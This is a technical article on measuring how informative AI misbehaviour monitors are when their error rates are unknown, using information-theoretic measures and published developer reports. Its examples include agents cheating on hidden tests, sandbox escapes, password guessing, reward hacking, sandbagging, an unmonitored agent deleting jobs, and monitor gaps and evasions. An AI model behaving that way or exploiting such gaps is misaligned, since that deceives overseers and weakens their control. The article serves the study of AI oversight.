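# Estimating how informative an AI monitor or evaluation is when its error rate is unknown

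## Monitors, error rates and mutual information

An AI monitor is a system that reads an AI model's behaviour or reasoning and outputs a verdict about it, such as whether the model cheated on a task. Developers usually build a monitor by giving a language model a description of the unwanted behaviour and a record of what another model did. An AI evaluation is a set of tests that developers run on a whole model, treating the result as a sign of something they can't observe directly, such as a tendency to deceive. In both cases, people act on a noisy signal about a hidden fact, and how much weight the signal deserves depends on how often it is wrong.

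The error rate of an AI monitor is often unknown. Mutual information, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, measures how much a noisy signal, such as a monitor's output, reveals about the fact behind it. Computing it appears to require a record of the hidden facts, which the monitor's users lack.

### A monitor for cheating in coding transcripts

Suppose a developer has AI agents write software and runs a monitor over their work to catch cheating. An agent might cheat by finding the hidden tests for a task and writing code that passes those tests and does nothing else. The monitor reads the *transcript*, X, which contains the agent's instructions, its commands, their output and perhaps its written reasoning. The *truth*, T, is 1 if the agent cheated and 0 if it did not. The *verdict*, M, is 1 if the monitor flags the transcript and 0 otherwise. Some monitors output a score instead, which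 a threshold turns into a verdict.

Three numbers determine the relation between T and M. The *base rate* is the share of transcripts that contain cheating. The *true positive rate*, also called recall, is the share of cheating transcripts that the monitor flags. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless transcripts that the monitor flags. With a base rate of 1%, a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.05, a batch of 10,000 transcripts divides as follows.

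| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags, about 15%, are correct, even though the monitor catches 90% of the transcripts that contain cheating. Harmless transcripts are so much more common that even a small error rate among them produces far more flags than the real cases do.

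These figures are invented, but a base rate near 1% is realistic for some kinds of misconduct. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes an analysis of 8,600 real coding transcripts. AI judges found severe overselling of success, such as declaring an unfinished task done, in 1.8% of sessions. This is the rate at which the judges flagged sessions, so the true rate could be higher or lower depending on their errors.

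### Why the error rates go unmeasured

Measuring a true positive rate requires cases in which the property is known to be present. If 1% of transcripts contain cheating, someone has to read about 10,000 randomly chosen transcripts to find 100 such cases, which takes about 1,700 hours at ten minutes a transcript. Even with 100 cases, an estimated true positive rate of 0.9 has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way.

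Reading only the 585 flagged transcripts takes much less work. It shows what share of the flags are right (the monitor's *precision*), but it leaves out the ten missed cases among the 9,415 unflagged transcripts, about one in 940. Developers therefore learn about false alarms through routine work but tend to discover misses by accident. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes how an outside partner noticed Fable 5.1 reading files outside its sandbox, the closed-off environment meant to contain it, in one of thousands of trials. The partner then searched its older records and found that the previous model, Fable 5, had done the same thing on the same evaluation.

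Anthropic acknowledges that some behaviours are so rare that no feasible number of investigations could characterise them well, and regards this as an inherent limitation of behavioural evaluations.

Labels can also be disputed. During training, some of Anthropic's computer-use tasks gave the model a login screen but no credentials, and the model learned to guess common passwords. Whether that is cheating or resourcefulness depends on what the task's designer meant to allow. Anthropic reports that its automated classifiers often could not determine whether behaviour in these environments was reward hacking (pursuing a high score by unintended means). Human readers make labelling errors too. Where informed people disagree about what a label covers, T is not well defined until someone writes down a rule.

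One way to measure a monitor's error rate is to construct cases where the truth is known in advance, so that researchers can count its errors directly. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) does this with 13 evaluations covering 24 environments. In some of them, the researchers change something in the model's surroundings, such as adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can find evidence of the change in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Others use problems with only a few possible solution routes, or outcomes that a program can check, such as whether a coding agent tampered with its score. OpenAI cautions that the results may not carry over to misbehaviour in ordinary use because the cases have limited realism. It adds that such tests reveal less about the monitor as models misbehave less often in them.

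### What developers publish

The closest published counterpart to the running case comes from Anthropic's training of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.8 look for episodes in which Mythos 5.1 tried to get answers or hidden tests from outside the task's materials, and judge whether the attempt earned reward. Opus 4.8 found rewarded cheating in about 0.06% of episodes on a large family of coding environments, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier Claude models. Unrewarded attempts were far more common. On the environments that Mythos 5.1 shared with recent models, Opus 4.8 flagged attempts in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes.

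Anthropic gives no true or false positive rate for the judge alongside these results, which matters because the reported rates are so low. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless episode in 1,700 would give a rate of 0.06% even if no cheating had earned reward. A judge that missed half of the rewarded cheating would give 0.06% when the real rate was 0.12%. The comparison between models is more reliable than the absolute figures because the same judge graded every model, but it still assumes that the judge errs equally often on each.

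More direct evidence on recall appears in Anthropic's April 2026 risk update on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. The company runs two monitors over its staff's use of AI agents. One reads only what the agent wrote, and the other also reads the prompts. Anthropic tested both on several kinds of material:

| Material | Monitor | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed pieces of misaligned reasoning | Outputs only | 72% |
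| Test conversations with a covert harmful side task, selected for stealthiness | Outputs only | 96% |
| Ordinary internal traffic | Outputs only | 1.2% |
| Constructed transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | Prompts and outputs | 100% |
| Real internal transcripts showing reckless behaviour or a security risk | Prompts and outputs | 5 of 7 |
| Ordinary internal traffic | Prompts and outputs | 1% |

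The rows for ordinary traffic nearly determine the false positive rate. If misconduct is rare, nearly all of that traffic is harmless, so the false positive rate cannot be much above the 1% or so that the monitors flag. The true positive rate cannot be estimated in a similar way. The figures from constructed cases run from 72% to 100%, and Anthropic reports about 0% for the best attack strategy that a tester from METR, an independent evaluation group, devised against the monitor that also reads prompts. Seven real incidents are too few to choose between these figures, because catching five out of seven is statistically compatible with any true positive rate from about 29% to 96%. Someone or something had also already noticed these incidents, so they were probably easier to catch than average. Anthropic's "best guess" is that the true positive rate is high for most misalignment risks from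 a coding agent.

Anthropic passes flagged transcripts through a second stage that discards 95% of them before human review. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, objects in *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* that Anthropic reports how often monitors flag constructed attacks but not how often those attacks reach human review. This is slightly too harsh, since the April update includes one such test, in which the second stage forwarded four of five planted transcripts. But five transcripts is a very small sample, and Anthropic regularly changes its filters without measuring the effect on recall.

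According to GovAI, OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. This is weak evidence that the monitor works well if employees notice only the obvious cases. GovAI knew of no other company that had published anything about using a model to review internal agents' actions after the fact.

A monitor's effective recall is lower still when it reads only a sample of the traffic. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a blogger's summary of the company's later report, lists sampling rates of 100% for reasoning in the most common agent setups, 0.2% for other internal traffic in which models use tools, and 0.02% for all remaining traffic. A monitor that flags 90% of the bad exchanges it reads, but reads only 0.2% of exchanges, flags 0.18% of all bad exchanges.

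### Entropy and mutual information

The two error rates and the base rate together determine how much a verdict reveals. Information theory combines them by measuring uncertainty before and after the verdict arrives. The *entropy* of the truth is its average uncertainty in bits:

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

where the sum runs over the possible values of T. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. At a base rate of 1% the entropy of T is only 0.081 bits, because anyone who guesses "no cheating" every time is already right 99% of the time. The *conditional entropy* is the average uncertainty that remains once the verdict is known:

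H(T|M) = Σ p(m) H(T|M = m)

Here H(T|M = m) is the entropy of T among the cases that received verdict m. *Mutual information* is the difference between the two:

I(T;M) = H(T) − H(T|M)

It equals zero exactly when verdict and truth are statistically independent, and it can never exceed H(T). The measure is symmetric, so H(M) − H(M|T) gives the same number. An equivalent formula compares the joint probabilities of T and M with those that independence would produce:

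I(T;M) = Σ p(t,m) log₂ [ p(t,m) / (p(t) p(m)) ]

In the running case, the probability of cheating after a flag is 90/585, or 15.4%, and the entropy at that probability is 0.619 bits. Without a flag the probability is 10/9,415, or 0.1%, with an entropy of 0.012 bits. Flags make up 5.85% of verdicts, so the average remaining uncertainty is

H(T|M) = 0.0585 × 0.619 + 0.9415 × 0.012 ≈ 0.048 bits

and the mutual information is 0.081 − 0.048 = 0.033 bits. The monitor removes about 41% of the uncertainty that was there to remove. A flag on its own actually increases uncertainty, from 0.081 to 0.619 bits, since it turns near-certainty that nothing happened into real doubt. The gain comes from averaging over both verdicts.

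The value of 0.033 is small largely because of the base rate. With the error rates held at 0.9 and 0.05, the amount of information the monitor gives changes greatly as cheating becomes more common. The base rates of 0.06% and 20% below are similar to the rates at which Anthropic's judge flagged rewarded cheating and attempts.

| Base rate | H(T), bits | I(T;M), bits | Share of uncertainty removed | Share of flags that are right |
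|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 0.0073 | 0.0021 | 28% | 1% |
| 1% | 0.081 | 0.033 | 41% | 15% |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.44 | 61% | 82% |
| 50% | 1 | 0.62 | 62% | 95% |

Mutual information therefore depends on both the monitor and the setting in which it is used. If a developer measures 0.62 bits in a test where half the transcripts are bad, they should expect about a nineteenth of that in use if only one real transcript in a hundred is bad.

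Not knowing the true positive rate also makes mutual information much more uncertain. If a monitor has a false positive rate of 1%, near the maximum that Anthropic's traffic figures suggest, and the base rate is 1%, then a true positive rate between 29% and 96% gives mutual information between 0.010 and 0.057 bits. Five catches out of seven are consistent with any true positive rate in that range.

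### Mutual information and the signal-to-noise ratio

Engineers often grade an instrument by its *signal-to-noise ratio* (SNR), the variance due to the quantity of interest divided by the variance due to noise. In one standard model, the Gaussian channel, mutual information and SNR carry the same message. Suppose that T is a continuous quantity, say the severity of an agent's misconduct, with a normal distribution of variance S. The monitor outputs M = T + noise, where the noise is independent of T and has a normal distribution of variance N. A normal variable with variance v has entropy ½ log₂(2πe·v), and M has variance S + N. Once T is fixed, only the noise still varies, so

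I(T;M) = ½ log₂(2πe(S + N)) − ½ log₂(2πe·N) = ½ log₂(1 + S/N) = ½ log₂(1 + SNR)

An SNR of 1 gives half a bit of mutual information, 3 gives one bit and 15 gives two. Inverting the formula gives SNR = 2^(2I) − 1, so we can compute either quantity from the other and use mutual information in place of a signal-to-noise ratio. Mutual information also applies to yes-or-no verdicts and written reports, for which a ratio of variances is awkward or meaningless. Running a monitor repeatedly on one transcript gives only a partial estimate of N, because it does not reveal errors that the monitor makes every time.

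The conversion is exact only for the Gaussian channel. A perfect yes-or-no monitor for cheating has no noise, so its SNR in the ordinary sense is infinite, yet at a base rate of 1% it provides only 0.081 bits. Putting 0.081 into the backward formula gives an "SNR" of about 0.12, which is low only because cheating is rare.

### What processing cannot add

The monitor does not observe cheating itself. The agent's conduct leaves traces in a transcript, and the monitor derives its verdict from the transcript. In symbols, T → X → M, which means that once X is fixed, M has no further dependence on T. The *data processing inequality* then states that

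I(T;M) ≤ I(T;X)

so a verdict can contain no more information about the truth than the transcript does. The proof takes a few lines. The information that X and M jointly hold about T splits up in two ways:

I(T;X) + I(T;M|X) = I(T;M) + I(T;X|M)

where the bar again means "given". The term I(T;M|X) is zero, because M adds nothing about T once X is known. The term I(T;X|M) cannot be negative, so I(T;M) cannot exceed I(T;X). The same reasoning, read from the other end of the chain, yields I(T;M) ≤ I(X;M): a verdict cannot reveal more about the truth than it reveals about the transcript.

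If an agent's cheating leaves no trace in the record, improving the monitor will not help. ai.rud.is recounts an incident in which an agent at Anthropic deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this because the agent was running outside the company's monitoring and there is no monitoring record to check. A richer record raises the limit on how informative a monitor can be. In almost every setting that OpenAI tested, monitors that read a model's chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that read only its actions and final outputs. The inequality does not guarantee such an improvement, since a monitor may make poor use of what it reads.

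The data processing inequality also applies to any processing of the verdict. Rounding a score to a yes or no, or filtering flags by a rule that uses only the flags, can lose information about T but cannot add any. A second monitor that goes back to the transcript may do better than the first, but I(T;X) limits it too. A monitor can exceed this limit only if it has another source of information, such as hidden test results, and those results should then be included in X.

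Every quantity in these formulas that bears on a monitor's quality involves the joint distribution of T and another variable. In the running case, the developer has only the bottom row of the first table, which gives the totals of 585 flagged and 9,415 unflagged transcripts. A monitor that flagged 585 transcripts at random would produce the same totals, but its mutual information with T would be zero. The developer can't use these totals to distinguish that monitor from one that supplies 0.033 bits, because nobody has recorded T.

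## Choosing a measure of informativeness

The developer has to choose a measure of informativeness before working out how to estimate it without the missing labels. Mutual information is one of several options, and they can rank the same two monitors differently. For a yes-or-no verdict, the five measures compared here all depend on the base rate p, the true positive rate a and the false positive rate f.

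### Five measures and the base rate

In these terms, mutual information is

I(T;M) = h(pa + (1−p)f) − p·h(a) − (1−p)·h(f)

where h(x) = −x log₂ x − (1−x) log₂(1−x) is the entropy of a yes-or-no variable that is "yes" with probability x. Medical researchers have used this quantity to grade diagnostic tests since the 1970s, as Benish (2020) recounts in *A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing*. When the property is rare, mutual information is nearly proportional to the base rate, so a low figure may mean that the monitor is poor or only that cheating is rare.

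The share of uncertainty removed, I(T;M)/H(T), is easier to interpret than mutual information because it runs from 0 to 1. It also falls as cheating becomes rarer, but more slowly. Another option is the *channel capacity*, the highest mutual information the monitor can reach at any base rate. It depends only on the error rates and is about 0.62 bits for this monitor, but that value applies to a population in which nearly half the transcripts contain cheating.

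*Youden's J* is simply the true positive rate minus the false positive rate:

J = a − f

J is 0 for a useless monitor, 1 for a perfect one and −1 for one that is always wrong. The monitor in the running example has a J of 0.85 at any base rate, as long as its error rates stay the same. Some studies instead report *balanced accuracy*, the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate (the share of harmless cases that the monitor leaves unflagged). It equals (1 + J)/2, so guessing gives 0.5. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) uses balanced accuracy as the main metric for eight monitors that look for errors in written reasoning.

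*Total-variation mutual information*, which Robertson and Koyejo (2025) use in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, compares the same two distributions as Shannon's measure does. It adds up absolute differences where Shannon's measure averages logarithms of ratios:

I_TV(T;M) = ½ Σ |p(t,m) − p(t)p(m)|

For a yes-or-no truth and verdict, this reduces to a short formula. The probability that a transcript contains cheating and gets a flag is pa. If truth and verdict were independent, it would be p times the overall flag rate, or p(pa + (1−p)f). The difference is

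pa − p(pa + (1−p)f) = p(1−p)(a − f) = p(1−p)J

The row and column totals are the same in both distributions, so the differences in each row and column must cancel. Each of the four cells therefore differs by p(1−p)J in one direction or the other. Adding the four absolute values and halving the sum gives

I_TV(T;M) = 2p(1−p)|J|

The measure's maximum is ½, which a perfect monitor reaches at a base rate of 50%. At a base rate of 1%, the monitor in the running example scores 0.0198 × 0.85, or about 0.017. A developer who knows the base rate can use this measure to calculate the size of J, but not its sign. The measure's main advantage is that it is bounded, which makes it easier to certify from limited data.

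The last candidate is the product of the true positive rate and the true negative rate, a(1−f). Like J, it does not depend on the base rate.

### OpenAI's choice of metric

*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, is the paper behind the OpenAI evaluations described earlier. It uses the product as its main metric and calls it g-mean², because it is the square of the geometric mean of the two rates. The paper compares how easily a monitor can read different models, which misbehave at different rates. Common metrics such as accuracy and the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) suit this comparison poorly because they change with the base rate of misbehavior even when the monitor's error rates do not.

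*CoT monitorability*, a blog post about this choice, describes a hypothetical monitor that is right 99% of the time on both cheating and harmless cases. Its F1 score is 0.99 on a model that cheats in 90% of tasks and 0.66 on a model that cheats in 1% of them. (The post gives 0.33 for the second model, but this doesn't match its own formula.) Comparing F1 scores would therefore make the better-behaved model look harder to monitor, although the product of the monitor's accuracies on cheating and harmless cases is 0.98 for both models.

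The product is also closely related to J. Expanding it gives

a(1−f) = J + (1−a)f

so it exceeds J by the miss rate times the false positive rate. For the running monitor the two figures are 0.855 and 0.85, and the choice between them hardly matters. It matters for weak monitors. A monitor that flags transcripts by tossing a coin has a J of 0 but a product of 0.25, as Guan and colleagues note. A monitor that catches 20% of cheating and flags 0.1% of harmless transcripts has a product of only 0.20, below the coin's, even though two-thirds of its flags are right at a base rate of 1%.

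Adding random noise to a monitor's output can raise the product. If a monitor catches all cheating but also flags 90% of harmless transcripts, its product is 1 × 0.1 = 0.10. Discarding half of its flags at random lowers the share of cheating it catches to 0.5 and the share of harmless transcripts it flags to 0.45, so the product rises to 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.275. By the data processing inequality, this cannot add information about which transcripts contain cheating, and it halves J and lowers both kinds of mutual information. The product is a reasonable summary of a good monitor, but it doesn't reliably show whether a weak one is informative.

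The product of the true positive and true negative rates also gives misses and false alarms equal weight. In the blog post's example, a monitor with a true positive rate of 0.64 and no false alarms gets the same score as one with both rates at 0.8, though the first misses 36% of misbehaviour and the second misses 20%. Guan and colleagues say that the true positive rate matters most for safety, as long as false alarms are not too frequent. But false alarms were the main cause of a low product in most of their tests of harmful behaviour where the product was low.

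Some of OpenAI's tests need a modified measure because nobody can label the individual cases. Suppose a model answers four-choice questions, and researchers add a hint pointing to one option. Without the hint, the model picks that option 25% of the time. With it, the model follows the hint in 80% of cases and otherwise guesses, so it picks the hinted option 85% of the time. The researchers see only these two rates, from which they can infer that the hint caused at least 0.60/0.85, or 71%, of the hinted answers. The real share is 0.80/0.85, or 94%. Guan and colleagues give a monitor a perfect sensitivity score if it flags at least 71% of the hinted answers. Such a monitor could still miss a quarter of the answers that the hint caused. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) proves that this score is an upper limit on the true sensitivity, and proposes reporting a lower limit next to it.

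The modified metric multiplies the sensitivity score by the geometric mean of two true negative rates, one from runs with the hint and one from runs without it. Keeping the rates separate stops a monitor from earning a high score on the easy runs without a hint while failing on runs with one. But one small group of cases can reduce the product to 0. In one setting of *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026), the monitor wrongly flagged all 15 cases in one such group, which would have made the score 0. The paper reports no score for that setting, and notes that using the corresponding rate from a related setting would have given 0.82. In *Value Leakage* (2026), both true negative rates are near 1 for every model, so differences in the score mostly reflect sensitivity.

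OpenAI has nevertheless made the metric something of a standard. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released the code and said that the system cards of OpenAI's future frontier reasoning models would include results. They also corrected a flaw that had made the score on a test of deliberate underperformance appear to fall late in a model's training. By then the model had mostly stopped underperforming, so the score was measuring random variation in its answers.

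### What mutual information ignores

Suppose someone swaps the monitor's verdicts, so that it flags 10% of cheating transcripts and 95% of harmless ones. Its mutual information stays at 0.033 bits and its total-variation mutual information stays at 0.017, because a user who knew about the swap could reverse it, but a user who didn't know would investigate the wrong transcripts. J changes from 0.85 to −0.85 and the product from 0.855 to 0.005, so either measure would reveal the swap.

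Mutual information is also unchanged by any reversible scrambling of a monitor's output. If a monitor uses a secret table to replace its verdict with a code number, the code carries all the information in the verdict, but a reader without the table learns nothing from it. Mutual information also does not depend on whether a monitor's stated probabilities are accurate. If a monitor reports a 90% chance of cheating whenever the real chance is 15%, the report is as informative, by this measure, as a report of 15% would be.

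Sewell (2024), in *Assessment of the quality of a prediction*, argues that these are reasons to use a different measure. An oracle that always names the wrong side of a coin provides one bit of mutual information, as much as one that always names the right side. Sewell accepts that a gambler could profit from either, but wants to grade the prediction as it stands, without a correction applied afterwards. The proposed measure is *apparent Shannon information*:

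ASI = Σ p(t,x) log₂ [ q(t|x) / p(t) ]

Here q(t|x) is the probability the monitor assigns to t after reading transcript x. Mutual information would instead use the probability of t that someone could infer from the monitor's output if they knew its error rates.

Suppose the monitor in the running case correctly reports a 0.1% chance of cheating for transcripts it does not flag, and reports the same fixed probability for every transcript it flags. The real chance of cheating after a flag is 15.4%.

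| Probability reported with a flag | Mutual information, bits | Apparent Shannon information, bits |
|---|---|---|
| 15.4% | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| 50% | 0.033 | 0.011 |
| 90% | 0.033 | −0.096 |
| 100% | 0.033 | −∞ |

If apparent Shannon information is negative, a user who took the reports at face value would do worse, on this measure, than one who always assumed the base rate. Apparent Shannon information never exceeds mutual information, and the two are equal when the stated probabilities are correct.

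Sewell gives several arguments for the measure. One is that forecasters cannot improve their expected score by misstating their beliefs. Another is that gains add up, so the gain from a first model to a third equals the gain from the first to the second plus the gain from the second to the third. The measure also has a betting interpretation, in which a gambler's money is multiplied after each outcome by q/p, where q is the probability the forecast gave that outcome and p is its prior probability. The money grows without limit in the long run only if the apparent Shannon information is positive.

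Sewell also cites two lists of desirable properties, and only this measure has all the properties on either list. This argument is weaker for monitors, because the proof assumes a forecast of a real-valued quantity, such as the time until a cancer returns. When the truth is yes or no, as it is for a monitor, a score based on the squared error of the stated probability also has the listed properties, once we subtract the score of the base rate.

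The measure also has practical limits. A plain verdict of "cheating" amounts to a probability of 100%, so any monitor that gives plain verdicts and sometimes errs scores minus infinity. Sewell does not recommend the measure for comparing such systems. A few confident mistakes can also heavily affect the average. In Sewell's cancer data, a single case lowered it from 0.112 to 0.096 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Most importantly for a developer without labels, the measure requires knowing each case's true outcome. A monitor and its mirror image can produce outputs with the same statistical structure but very different apparent Shannon information.

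### Equal information, different uses

Monitor A is the one in the running case, with a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.05. Monitor B catches only half the cheating but flags one harmless transcript in a thousand. At a base rate of 1%, they compare as follows:

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| False positive rate | 0.05 | 0.001 |
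| Mutual information, bits | 0.033 | 0.032 |
| Share of uncertainty removed | 41% | 39% |
| Youden's J | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Total-variation mutual information | 0.017 | 0.010 |
| True positive rate × true negative rate | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Flags per 10,000 transcripts | 585 | 60 |
| Share of flags that are right | 15% | 83% |
| Missed cases per 10,000 transcripts | 10 | 50 |

The monitors provide nearly equal mutual information, but A is well ahead on the other three measures. The ranking by mutual information also depends on the base rate. B provides more than A when the base rate is below about 0.6%, but at 20% A provides 0.44 bits and B only 0.26.

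A would make a good first filter, because a second stage can discard A's false alarms but cannot recover the cases that B misses. B would be better for stopping an agent automatically, because A would interrupt 495 harmless runs in every 10,000, while B would interrupt about ten.

We can make this precise by assigning a loss to each kind of error. Suppose the developer must decide whether to block each agent's work. Blocking harmless work has a loss of 1 unit, and letting cheating through has a loss of c units. The table gives the total loss per 10,000 transcripts if the developer makes the best use of each monitor, which sometimes means ignoring it.

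| Cost of a missed case (c) | No monitor | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| 12 | 1,200 | 615 | 610 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 1,495 | 5,010 |
| 500 | 9,900 | 5,495 | 9,900 |

When c is below 5.5, monitor A is worthless for this decision, because so few of its flags are right that blocking the flagged work does more harm than good. When c is above 198, monitor B is worthless, because it misses so much that the developer should block everything. The two monitors are equally valuable when c is just over 12. No measure in the earlier table includes c, so the developer couldn't use any of them to decide which monitor to buy.

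### Blackwell's ordering

Sometimes one monitor is better than another no matter how much each kind of error matters. In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell proved exactly when this happens. He used *experiment* to mean any signal whose probabilities depend on the truth, which includes a monitor's verdict. One experiment is *more informative* than another if every decision maker would do at least as well with it, whatever their prior beliefs and values. This holds exactly when the other experiment is a *garbling* of it, meaning that someone could reproduce the other signal by adding random noise to the better one without looking at the truth.

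If B is a garbling of A, anyone with A can add the noise themselves and then act as they would have acted on B, so A can never be worse than B. The converse is much harder to prove.

For yes-or-no monitors, the condition can be checked with two ratios. A flag from monitor A is 0.9/0.05 = 18 times as likely on a cheating transcript as on a harmless one. Adding noise to A's verdicts can only weaken that evidence, so no garbling of A can produce a flag with a ratio above 18. Monitor B's flags have a ratio of 500, so B is not a garbling of A. The absence of a flag from A is 0.1/0.95 = 0.11 times as likely on a cheating transcript as on a harmless one. For B this ratio is 0.50, which is weaker evidence that the transcript is harmless, so A is not a garbling of B either. One monitor is better than another for every purpose only if its flags are at least as strong evidence that a transcript is cheating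 and the absence of a flag is at least as strong evidence that it is harmless.

This test leaves most pairs of monitors unranked. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2022), in *Comparison of Experiments in Monotone Problems*, note that Blackwell's ordering makes "rather few" experiments comparable, and they extend it by restricting what decision makers may value. A single number ranks every pair of monitors or ties them. But if neither monitor is a garbling of the other, some decision makers would do better with the first and others with the second, so any single ranking is wrong for some of them.

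*Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) gives an example that can be translated into two monitors. One catches 90% of cheating and never raises a false alarm, while the other catches all cheating and flags 10% of harmless transcripts. At a base rate of 50%, they tie on all five measures above. Yet neither is a garbling of the other, and the paper gives a set of payoffs for which one is worth more.

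A signal that carries more information can even lead to a lower expected payoff. In another of their examples, the truth has three possible values, one of which does not affect the decision maker's payoff. One signal carries 0.31 bits about the truth and allows an expected payoff of 1/2. The other carries 0.66 bits but allows only 3/8, because much of that information is about the irrelevant value.

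Like mutual information, Blackwell's ordering treats a monitor and a copy with its outputs flipped as equally informative, because it assumes that decision makers know the error rates and respond optimally to the signal. A developer who does not know the error rates cannot count on getting as much value from either monitor as such a decision maker would.

### Which measure suits which purpose

If the developer has one decision to make and can roughly estimate the costs of the errors, expected cost is the right measure and the others are substitutes for it. But these costs are often hard to estimate. *Fifty years of Shannon information theory in assessing the accuracy and agreement* reports that Good and Card faced the same difficulty in medicine in 1971 and proposed mutual information as a "quasi-utility", a stand-in for the real value of a test. Mutual information is a reasonable choice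 when many people will use a monitor for purposes that nobody can list in advance, provided they know how to interpret its output.

J is the best single number for comparing a monitor's performance across models that misbehave at different rates. It is independent of the base rate, it shows when verdicts are inverted, and random noise cannot bring it closer to 1. Mutual information, reported with the base rate and the share of uncertainty removed, is better for describing how much a monitor reveals about a particular stream of traffic. Mutual information also works on a full range of scores, whereas J and the product need a threshold. In heart-disease data that Benish describes, reducing six categories of an exercise test to a positive or negative result lost about a third of the information. If people will act directly on a monitor's stated probabilities, apparent Shannon information is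 the appropriate measure, but computing it requires labels.

Both kinds of mutual information also obey the data processing inequality, so a developer without labels can sometimes bound them using only the monitors' outputs. The bound doesn't show whether the monitor is more like A or more like B, so anyone who learns the two error rates should publish them as well. A reader can calculate all five measures from those rates and the base rate, but can't work out how much cheating a monitor misses from knowing only that it provides 0.03 bits.

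## What one monitor's outputs show, and what repeated runs add

The easiest evidence to collect about a monitor is its own verdicts, which require only running it. A yes-or-no monitor's verdicts can be summarized in one number, the *alarm rate*, which is the share of transcripts it flags.

### One equation in three unknowns

Flags come from cheating transcripts that the monitor catches and from harmless ones that it flags by mistake, so the alarm rate r is

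r = pa + (1−p)f

The developer observes r but not the base rate p, the true positive rate a or the false positive rate f. One equation cannot fix three unknowns. An alarm rate of 10% fits a perfect monitor if 10% of transcripts contain cheating. It also fits an alarm that ignores the transcripts and goes off at random one time in ten. Many other combinations fit it too:

| Base rate | True positive rate | False positive rate | Youden's J | I(T;M), bits |
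|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.469 |
| 1% | 0.9 | 0.092 | 0.81 | 0.026 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.108 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.111 | −0.11 | 0.016 |

More data would not help distinguish between the rows of the table. Running the monitor on ten million transcripts would give a more precise alarm rate, but every row predicts a rate of exactly 10%.

A monitor that outputs a score has the same problem. Its scores may fall into two clear groups, but those groups could just as well reflect transcript length or programming language as cheating.

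The verdicts do give an upper limit on mutual information. Since I(T;M) = H(M) − H(M|T), and a conditional entropy of verdicts cannot be negative,

I(T;M) ≤ H(M)

At an alarm rate of 10%, the limit is 0.469 bits, which the perfect monitor in the first row reaches. The monitor in the running case flags 5.85% of transcripts, so its limit is 0.32 bits, about ten times the 0.033 bits it provides.

The verdicts alone cannot give a tighter upper limit, or any lower limit above zero. Suppose the truth matches the verdict in some share of transcripts, and in the rest is drawn at random, independently of the verdict, with the same 10% chance of cheating. As that share falls from 100% to zero, mutual information falls smoothly from H(M) to zero, while the alarm rate stays at 10%.

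The limit is most useful for monitors that rarely flag anything. A monitor that flags one transcript in a thousand provides at most 0.011 bits per transcript, however accurate it is. For a monitor that gives scores from 0 to 100, H(M) can be as high as 6.7 bits. A limit that high adds no constraint when the truth is yes or no, because the truth then has an entropy of at most 1 bit.

Knowing the base rate mostly helps narrow the false positive rate, leaving the true positive rate uncertain. If the developer in the running case somehow learned that 1% of transcripts contain cheating, the equation would put the false positive rate between 4.9% and 5.9%. The true positive rate could still be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the mutual information anywhere from 0 to 0.042 bits.

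### Two noisy copies of one signal

Engineers and microscopists have a similar problem. A recording contains a signal of variance S and noise of variance N, and its total variance gives only the sum S + N. A second recording of the same signal makes it possible to separate S from N.

Bershad and Rockmore (1974), in *On estimating signal-to-noise ratio using the sample correlation coefficient*, worked out how to estimate this ratio from the correlation between two versions of a random signal, each with its own noise. Frank and Al-Ali (1975), in *Signal-to-noise ratio of electron micrographs obtained by cross correlation*, applied the idea to electron microscope images. Biological samples are sensitive to radiation, so microscopists use low doses of electrons, and the noise in a single image is often stronger than the signal.

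Write the two recordings as

x = s + n₁ and y = s + n₂

where all three parts have an average of zero, the two noises have equal variance, and neither noise is correlated with the signal or with the other noise. Multiplying x by y gives four products: s², s·n₂, n₁·s and n₁·n₂. The last three average to zero, so the covariance of x and y is S. Each recording has variance S + N, and the correlation between them is therefore

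ρ = S/(S + N)

It follows that 1 − ρ = N/(S + N). Dividing the first expression by the second gives

SNR = S/N = ρ/(1−ρ)

With a correlation of 0.8, the signal-to-noise ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4. If signal and noise are also normally distributed, the Gaussian formula from earlier gives the information that one copy carries about the signal:

I(s;x) = ½ log₂(1 + 4) = 1.16 bits

The two copies carry less information about each other. For two normal variables with correlation ρ, mutual information is −½ log₂(1 − ρ²), so

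I(x;y) = −½ log₂(1 − 0.64) = 0.74 bits

The difference arises because only one noise separates a copy from the signal, while two noises separate the copies from each other. The signal accounts for 80% of the variance of x, but y accounts for only 64% of it. In general,

I(x;y) = I(s;x) − ½ log₂(1 + ρ)

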